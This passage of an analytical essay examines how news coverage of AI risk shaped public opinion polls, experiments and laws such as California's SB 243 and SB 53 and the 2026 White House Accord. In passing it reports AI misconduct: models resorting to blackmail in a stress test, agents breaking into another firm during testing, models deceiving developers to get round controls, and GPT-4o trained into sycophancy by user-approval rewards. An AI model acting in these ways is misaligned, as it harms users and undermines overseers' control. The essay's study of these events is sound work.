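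This is a good answer to the charge of panic, because the networks were reporting a belief that important people really held, but it doesn't answer Linehan. Researchers had spent those years giving reasons as well as numbers, and the reasons reached the public more slowly. On October 26, six weeks after Guthrie's "Doomsday warning!", the New York Times published an article on how training produces rogue behaviour and another on what experts thought the rules for AI companies should be.

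## What coverage does to public understanding

Some critics of the September coverage complained that time spent on extinction left less for pollution and lost jobs. The researchers Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made a similar complaint in Nature in 2016, years before ChatGPT, writing that fears about AI's future were distracting people from the risks of systems already in use. In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence extinction statement, a Nature editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers that line.

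*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes two pointed criticisms of talk about extinction from AI. Timnit Gebru has called it a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use it to look concerned about safety, which eases the pressure on them over harms they already cause.

Coverage of extinction risk from AI might make readers care less about biased software, or it might lead governments and funders to spend less on the problem. Only the effect on readers has been tested directly in an experiment.

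### The headline experiments

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments on a website that pays research participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose their predictions after seeing the results.

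One group of participants saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic danger. A second group saw five about its present harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

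The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. If coverage of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of those harms.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Significant after correction? |
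|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI can cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likely within ten years | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likely within ten years | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Size of the impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Size of the impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

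The correction is necessary because anyone who tests dozens of hypotheses will get some positive results by luck. Six of the seven changes went against the distraction claim, though only one of those six is firm. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 in May, was the largest change in the table, but the bigger June experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a more careful claim than their title makes.

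In the June experiment, every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, but rated the two about equally serious if they happened.

Reading five headlines is different from following the news for years, and the experiments can't show whether the effects lasted even a week. The questions also named the present harms, but someone who has seen only extinction stories for a month may not think of biased software until a researcher mentions it. McCombs and Shaw avoided this problem in 1968 by asking voters what concerned them most. Participants in the experiments could also raise their ratings of both dangers at once, whereas a newscast has limited time.

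The experiments are still strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that fear of one danger pushes out fear of another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, agrees but considers the questions about funding and regulators' attention still open. Arvind Narayanan had told the BBC in 2023 that extinction warnings were a distraction. He praised the paper and wrote that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

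### Which messages make people want to act

A headline can raise concern without leading anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which warnings about AI would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction.

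Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling, so nobody could call every message important. Each message came up about three times per person, and its score depended on how often people picked it as best or worst. Jobs scored highest, children also did well, and extinction came last. According to the paper's summary, extinction did worst in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

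Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement, then rose in August 2025 after news stories about a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

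The researchers write that warnings about extinction moved them to act, and they hope that campaigns about jobs and children will produce rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their test used forced choices, so the scores are relative and don't show whether the extinction messages moved nobody or almost as many people as the messages about jobs. Three messages on each theme is also a small sample, and one odd line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

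Eleven months later, Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction led the evening news. Trippenbach and colleagues had suggested in their paper that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such a message. That claim now looks too strong.

The attention Coxon got counts less against the test itself, which compared anonymous slogans, whereas his warning came from an insider soon after a real break-in. It also fits the paper's broader argument that people respond to concrete cases. Views of a post are also a poor measure of action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend tracking donations to campaign groups and the groups' membership, which would better show whether the events of September mobilised anyone.

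### Belief, worry and priority

Polls since 2025 have found that anywhere from 16% to 73% of Americans see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Much of the difference comes from what pollsters asked. A person may believe that AI will probably cause extinction, worry that it might, or want politicians to deal with the risk before other problems, and any one of these can be true without the others.

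The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

| Out of 100 voters | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
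|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI is likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Do not | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether people treated it as a political priority. About 7% of those who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue (2 in 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). The published figures are rounded, so there may be no difference.

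It's unfair to say that all of these voters "don't care." Some might rank AI third among their concerns, expect the danger to arrive in fifty years, or doubt that any politician can do anything about it, while having more immediate worries such as rent. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data for The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until they see AI's effects in their own lives. People can also easily tell a pollster that something is likely without having thought about what would follow.

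In October 2025, 53% of American adults had told Yahoo and YouGov that it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*. The true figure is unlikely to have halved in seven months. The difference in wording probably matters more than the small differences between registered voters and adults in general. "Destroy humanity" can mean less than killing everyone. Android Central's columnist, for example, wrote that he would mostly have answered as the majority did, but he expected a society ruined by convincing fakes.

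"Somewhat likely" also includes people who merely can't rule something out. In the same poll, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that people could no longer control it. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents gave both answers. A person can think two conflicting futures are both fairly likely without being confused, but counting them as believing in either one overstates how settled their views are.

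Ten weeks before that poll, YouGov had asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% chose AI, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A person who thinks AI is somewhat likely to destroy humanity may still think several other causes are more likely.

People who tell pollsters they are "concerned" about extinction may mean that they think it's likely or that it would be terrible. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation.

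News stories can change the meaning of poll answers. On September 16, 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of people saw a moderate risk. The same day, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Both stories were probably about the same poll, in which case the Common Dreams headline presented an estimate of risk as fear.

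### Polls before September 2026

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that long-running, comparable polls about AI are rare. One of the best is from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was still 52% in June 2026.

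The rise coincided with the release of ChatGPT, Bing's threats and the two open letters of 2023, but also with millions of people trying a chatbot for the first time. Over the following three years, the press covered Gemini's historical images and the blackmail test, and the overall figure hardly moved. This doesn't show that the stories had no effect, because a question about daily life is a poor way to detect fear of extinction.

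Although the overall share stayed flat, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while older groups changed much less. Worry about work is a likely reason, since the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% over the same two years. Young adults may follow different news from their parents, but many were also looking for a first job.

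The closest thing to a trend on extinction comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked, in the same words, how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. In early April 2023, days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Another YouGov (2023) poll put the figure at 43% that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported 36% in late 2024. YouGov (2025) then found a rise from 37% in March to 43% at the end of June, a week after Anthropic announced that 16 models had resorted to blackmail.

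Concern was higher after prominent warnings and lower when the warnings faded, as agenda-setting theory would predict, but the evidence is thin. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so a 6-point rise between two polls of that size is barely larger than chance could produce. Nobody asked the participants whether they had heard of the blackmail test.

### Polls after the September warnings

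Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, at the end of September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. YouGov's figure fifteen months earlier was 43%, but the questions differ too much for the two polls to show a rise in concern. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than the idea of AI ending the human race, which YouGov asked about.

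Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share was almost unchanged in September, at 53%. The larger change came earlier, when it rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March.

The other comparison concerns the pace of AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% held that view in an AP-NORC poll from September 24 to 28. The Washington Stand reported a similar result from an earlier Pew survey, in which 68% of women and 58% of men, an average of about 63%, said AI was moving too fast. The more recent result may therefore not be a response to the warnings.

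Poll answers about AI's dangers have changed more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a poll from September 18 to 21, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of warnings. People became more worried about AI's gravest risks, while their expectations for everyday life stayed about the same. If the warnings were responsible, September resembled the headline experiments on a much larger scale.

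The rise did not extend to conservatives, however. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The two groups may have diverged partly because they watch different channels, or because coverage of Trump's dispute with the AI companies encouraged people to choose a side. But the surveys are three years apart, so what happened in September can't explain all of the change.

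The AP-NORC poll found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported the results for the Associated Press and interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. People could call every goal in this poll important, so it doesn't show whether AI had become a higher priority for them. The Argument's question, which lets people choose only two issues, would be a better test.

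### Whether coverage caused the changes

Coverage, events and personal experience all changed at once, and the polls cannot separate their effects on opinion. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good also rose. Frequent use of AI has gone along with both worry and optimism. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. But in June 2025, about half of weekly users expected AI to be good for society, and 27% expected it to be bad.

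People can check news about AI and jobs against what happens at work, but they can't check news about loss of control in the same way. Almost nobody outside OpenAI and Hugging Face experienced the July break-in, so everyone else learned of it from the news, from social media or from someone who had read about it there. Because they knew of the break-in only through these accounts, it is more useful to ask whether a different account would have worried them more or less than to ask whether the event or the coverage worried them.

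An experiment could answer that by giving people different real reports of the break-in, such as one saying the agent "ran amok" and one comparing the agent to a student stealing an answer key. Hoes and Gilardi's method would suit this well, although their own study compared topics rather than explanations. To measure the effect of months of coverage, researchers would have to question the same people before and after, and record what they watched.

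### What people know about the reasons for worry

Hardly any evidence shows whether the public understands why some researchers fear AI. The major polls ask whether people are worried, but none of those described here asks people to explain misalignment or how an AI system might escape control. The 73% who were concerned about human survival could have been thinking of the Terminator films, a terrorist with a new virus, or a system that resists shutdown.

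In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 55% said they understood the issues around AI at least a fair amount. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. This is weak evidence that knowledge causes concern, because people often overrate their knowledge and worried people may read more.

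In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. Two weeks earlier, the networks had led with warnings that were mainly about AI escaping control. The majority's answer is reasonable, since AI researchers also named malicious use most often in the University College London survey. But the result suggests that many people who told pollsters they feared for human survival were thinking of a different danger from the one Coxon and Hubinger had described.

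The closest thing to a test of knowledge is a survey of AI experts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked them which ideas from safety research they had heard of. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence", the name for the 2015 research agenda's argument about avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. Someone can understand the argument without knowing its name, but if most of these experts hadn't heard the term, few newspaper readers will have. Field also gave each expert one of four short passages, chosen at random, to see whether different arguments changed their reactions. One was by Stuart Russell on alignment, and another was a WIRED article about misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction. Nobody seems to have tried this with the public and then asked people to explain the argument in their own words.

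## What coverage does to laws and government programmes

Some lawmakers respond to a news story within days, without waiting for public opinion. But a rule that follows soon after a story may have other causes. There is better evidence of the story's influence if the rule cites it, as the "woke AI" order did in effect when it listed complaints about Gemini's pictures. An official's own account of what prompted them also helps, though politicians cite stories to support bills they already wanted.

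Coverage is hard to separate from the other possible causes of a law or programme. A death can alarm a legislator who hears about it from the family. Companies and campaigners lobby, lawsuits make documents public, and politicians learn from polls what voters want. Newspapers report on all of these, so a law that seems to result from a story may result from what the story describes.

### What researchers have measured

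*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, notes that research on how the AI policy agenda forms is limited. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned AI between 2017 and 2019 with 1,477 Twitter posts about AI by members of Congress. In weeks when the newspaper's coverage was one standard deviation above normal, members posted about 13% more. The newspaper also published about 8% more in weeks when members posted more, so coverage and posts may have influenced each other, or both may have responded to events.

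The link was clearest for articles about innovation and the economy. For articles about ethics, a category that included bias and safety, the link could have been due to chance. Schiff then used a second method, which measured effects in later weeks and accounted for the public's posts, and found that the newspaper's effect could have been zero. Posting about AI also doesn't show that someone would vote for a law.

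In late 2021, Schiff and a colleague at Purdue University worked with a think tank on an experiment in which they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information, and the stories did just as well at getting offices to click on a link or sign up for a webinar (LSE, the London School of Economics' blog, 2024). Stories can apparently get legislators' attention even on a technical subject, but it is less clear whether they change legislators' priorities. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from a New York University research centre, found that state legislators respond both to constituents and to national politicians.

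### Two teenagers' deaths and California's SB 243

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and Kevin Roose reported the case in the New York Times under the headline "Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?" In December a Texas family sued over a chatbot that had allegedly encouraged their autistic 17-year-old to harm himself. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle several such cases. The filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026), and no court has decided whether the chatbots caused the harm.

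State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, in January 2025. There is good evidence that news stories helped make the case for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that April, calls the concern "not just hypothetical" and supports this with long extracts from the Washington Post, the Associated Press and Roose's article. But the stories had come out of lawsuits, and Garcia testified for the bill herself, so legislators would have heard about her son without the coverage.

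The Senate had already passed the bill by 28 votes to 5 when a second death made the news. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had killed himself in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times was the first to report the suit, on August 26, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims*.

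The next day Padilla wrote to his fellow legislators, "When I read Adam's story, I was disgusted" (California Senate, 2025). He argued that, because of the case, SB 243 had to keep covering general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as those marketed as companions. He thus tied his reaction to a specific provision, although he also cited the court filings.

That provision survived, but most of the bill's stricter terms did not. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the September 4 version, lists several changes made nine days after Hill's story. The table compares the April bill with the law in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

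| | Bill in April 2025 | Law signed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging more use | Companies must take reasonable steps to prevent it | No rule |
| Reminders that the chatbot isn't human | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | At the start if a reasonable person could be misled; every three hours for known minors |
| Outside audits | Regular | None |
| Users who mention suicide | Refer them to a crisis service | Refer them to a crisis service, and have a protocol against producing suicide content |
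| Yearly report to the state | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the company referred users to crisis services, and its protocols, from July 2027 |
| Lawsuits by injured users | Yes | Yes |

The campaign group Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support for SB 243, warning that the bill would give parents "a false sense of protection". TechNet, which represents technology companies, still opposed it because its definition of a companion chatbot was broad enough to include general-purpose models. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1. Adam's parents had backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, as ArcaMax reported, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13, the day he signed SB 243.

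Padilla's office gave the press some of the credit, writing in the California Senate's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* that the dangers had become apparent "as stories of disastrous outcomes mount in the media". The votes are consistent with this, because after the Raine story hardly anyone wanted to oppose a bill about children and suicide, but the bill's terms are more consistent with lobbying. It seems that publicity made the bill hard to vote against but that lobbyists could still weaken it.

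### The federal inquiry

On September 11, 2025, sixteen days after Hill's story, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to provide information about their chatbots' effects on children. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI's parent company. The FTC (2025) asked how they make money from users' engagement, develop characters and test for harm. The orders are part of a study that has no specific law enforcement purpose, and such studies often take years, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

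The FTC's announcement doesn't mention any news story or death. Sixteen days is a short time to draft detailed orders to seven companies, so the commission may have started before Hill's story appeared. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that her story influenced the commission.

The evidence is stronger for a Reuters story from four weeks earlier. Reuters had obtained internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day, citing the report. He had not learned of the rules through a lawsuit or from a grieving family. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The effect of the reporting is easy to separate from that of the underlying event, because outsiders would not otherwise have known about the rules.

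### How OpenAI trained a chatbot to flatter

Sycophancy is the chatbot fault that most directly connects how companies train models with harm to users. OpenAI accidentally demonstrated this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

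OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. During training, the model writes answers and the company scores them using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and likely to please. The model then becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The update added a signal based on how often users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

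The balance between quality and pleasing the user can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a user plans to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A cautious answer gets 8 out of 10 for quality and 4 for pleasing the user, while an enthusiastic one gets 6 and 9. If quality makes up 90% of the total, the cautious answer scores higher, by 7.6 to 6.3. If the two count equally, the enthusiastic answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6, and training pushes the model towards answers like it.

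OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The automated tests gave good results but did not measure sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it, so users' approval, which had helped to cause the fault, also helped it get through the checks. Some expert testers thought that the model felt "slightly off", but the company overruled them.

This was the same kind of misalignment as in OpenAI's boat race, but in a system that hundreds of millions of people were using.

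### Whether the coverage connected the deaths with training

At first the press treated sycophancy mainly as an irritation. CNN called the withdrawn version "annoying" in its headline. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* explained the thumbs-up signal in early May 2025, before anyone had reported Adam Raine's death.

The August stories about Adam concentrated on what ChatGPT had written to him and on OpenAI's conduct. DW, for example, reported the allegation that Sam Altman had released GPT-4o despite internal safety concerns in order to outdo Google. That allegation identifies haste as a cause but doesn't explain how haste would lead a chatbot to discourage a boy from confiding in his family. OpenAI came closer to an explanation when it acknowledged to reporters that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

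Reporters could defend the broad claim that companies had trained chatbots to be agreeable without testing how this affected people in distress. They would have been wrong to blame the withdrawn update for either death, because Adam died two weeks before its release and Sewell had used another company's chatbot. Safety training that wears off in a long conversation is also a different fault from flattery, though a chatbot with both faults is more dangerous than a chatbot with just one.

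In November 2025, a New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), compared OpenAI's adjustments to ChatGPT to turning a dial that unsettled some users' minds. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* says they learned that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but lost the argument when tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says they also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. Those cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, but the investigation gave readers a cause,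 a decision and the people responsible for it. It was published about six weeks after Newsom signed SB 243.

Legislators' staff had found the connection sooner. *Companion Chatbots*, a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary, attributes sycophancy to reinforcement learning, which trains models using reward signals, and cites CNN's report on GPT-4o. It also describes a "documented case" in which a chatbot encouraged a user to go back to methamphetamine to cope with work. The case closely matches a 2024 experiment in which AI researchers used a fictional user. If it is the same case, the analysis omits that it was a test, as many accounts of the blackmail test did.

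News stories directly prompted some of this policy work. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy credits an earlier article by Hill about ChatGPT drawing users into delusions. SB 243 regulates how a chatbot responds when someone mentions suicide, but it leaves companies free to train chatbots on users' approval. The April version's rule against encouraging more use would have come closer to addressing the cause, but legislators had removed it by September.

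### Britain's summit and safety institute

The British government took up loss of control in 2023, within months of the pause letter. In April, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. On May 24 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The one-sentence extinction statement came out six days later, and Sunak then told the public that the government was looking carefully at the risk. In June he announced a summit and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of the taskforce. Two months earlier, Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race to "God-like AI".

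In a speech that October, Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced models. He warned that in the most extreme and unlikely case humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted the extinction statement as evidence. The signatories had written the statement partly to attract coverage, so the press may well have helped persuade him. But Sunak had heard from three of them in person before it came out, and those conversations are at least as good an explanation for his concern.

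At the Bletchley Park summit in November, twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks. It described the problem more fully than most newspaper stories had that spring. But the declaration was not binding, and the companies' promise to let governments test new models was voluntary.

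In February 2025 a new government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. The renaming came three days after Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of a later summit in Paris. It reflected new political priorities in both countries, and there is no good evidence that coverage caused it. The institute went on studying loss of control under its new name. It had been set up during a wave of publicity, but by then it had staff and a budget, so it could continue after the publicity faded.

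### Who paid for AI advisers in Washington

Advisers can also bring an idea to lawmakers without the press. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that spent heavily on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, was funding the salaries of AI policy staff in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government. Critics told Politico that this network was steering Congress towards speculative dangers and away from harms such as bias. They also argued that licences for advanced models would favour leading companies, some of which had ties to the foundation and its funders.

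Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. That answers the suggestion that the foundation chose people to carry out its wishes, but it doesn't settle the concern, which also applies to the Tarbell Center's journalists, about which subjects get attention. A congressional office with one AI expert will probably hear most about whatever that expert thinks is important.

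Politico claimed in a headline that the network "took over Washington". Three years later that looks exaggerated, since Congress has passed no law on loss of control. The reporting is still a useful check on the idea that coverage drives policy. A senator who asked about runaway AI in 2023 may have got the question from the news, a staff member or a company's chief executive, and readers can't tell which from the hearing transcript.

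### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the state's first attempt at a law on catastrophic AI risk, but the bill did not become law. Introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued them over catastrophes their models caused. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

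Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024. Shortly before, he had publicly asked which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and said he couldn't solve for everything. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by size alone and might give the public "a false sense of security". The bill had received heavy coverage, so lack of attention can't explain the veto. But its supporters had no case to present to a committee like that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot.

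Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and mentioned growing evidence of models that deceive their developers. Wiener based much of his next bill, SB 53, on the report, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and may not punish employees who raise alarms. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get round controls, but not if the deception occurs in a test designed to bring it out, so the blackmail test would not have counted. Many headlines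 had missed this distinction between a stress test and an accident.

The law has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and no outside audits.

### The White House Accord and the bills of 2026

The federal government acted much faster after the extinction warnings led the evening news in September 2026. On September 29, fifteen days after the first broadcast, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

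A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3, AI companies agreed with the task force to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two sides also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The agreement is "nonbinding", according to Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a deadline will not be breaking the law.

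The main evidence that the broadcasts mattered is the timing, which is fairly persuasive because Trump had called the fears a hoax on the day the broadcasts began. But there are other explanations for the speed. The companies were asking for coordination, their models had broken into other firms that summer, and an election was five weeks away. A voluntary agreement also needed no vote in Congress and suited an industry that might otherwise have faced a law.

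Members of Congress have put forward stronger measures. Transformer reported in December on three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

| | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
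| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies; developers are liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties; the government may limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of these bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Its liability rule would closely fit the break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. The resemblance suggests that a real incident gave legislators something more definite to write rules about than the warnings of 2023 had.

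### The two paths compared

Child safety looks like the faster path from a story to a binding rule.

| | UK institute | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage that started the clock | Pause letter, March 2023 | Pause letter, March 2023 | Sewell Setzer's death, October 2024 |
| Time until the government acted | 7 months | 30 months | Just under 12 months |
| Evidence officials cited | The extinction statement | A report by experts | News stories, lawsuits and a mother's testimony |
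| What companies must do | Nothing; testing is voluntary | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Refer suicidal users to help, remind minors that the chatbot isn't human, and report to the state |

But the difference depends on which story we count from. The analyses of SB 243 also cite a Belgian man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot about climate change. The Brussels Times reported his death on March 28, 2023, the day before the pause letter came out. Counted from that report, SB 243 took just over 30 months, slightly longer than SB 53. The death in Belgium put little pressure on California, but a local case with a parent willing to testify apparently put a lot.

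The two bills differed more clearly in their evidence. Supporters of SB 243 could show legislators a chat log and introduce them to Megan Garcia. The case for SB 53 rested on arguments about what future models might do, and the bill advanced after a panel of experts had turned those arguments into recommendations. This fits the message test in which warnings about children did better than warnings about extinction. It also means that a danger may have to hurt someone before legislators act on it quickly, which is a poor way to handle irreversible harm.

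Neither law tells companies how to train their models. Some restraint is reasonable, because legislators don't know which reward signals are safe, and a rule written for the methods of 2025 might already be out of date. Outside audits would have been one way to examine training without prescribing it. SB 1047 and an early version of SB 243 both included them, but the two laws Newsom signed did not. Audits returned in 2026 as something companies had agreed to do voluntarily.

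In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed lawsuits against OpenAI that combined claims about harm to users with claims about "rogue" agents. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states accuse the company of calling its products safe when they encouraged suicide and built dependence through sycophancy. On rogue agents, the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about Hugging Face. Much of the argument resembles earlier suits against Meta, which had agreed to a large settlement in August, so the states had a legal model as well as a year of news coverage. Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.
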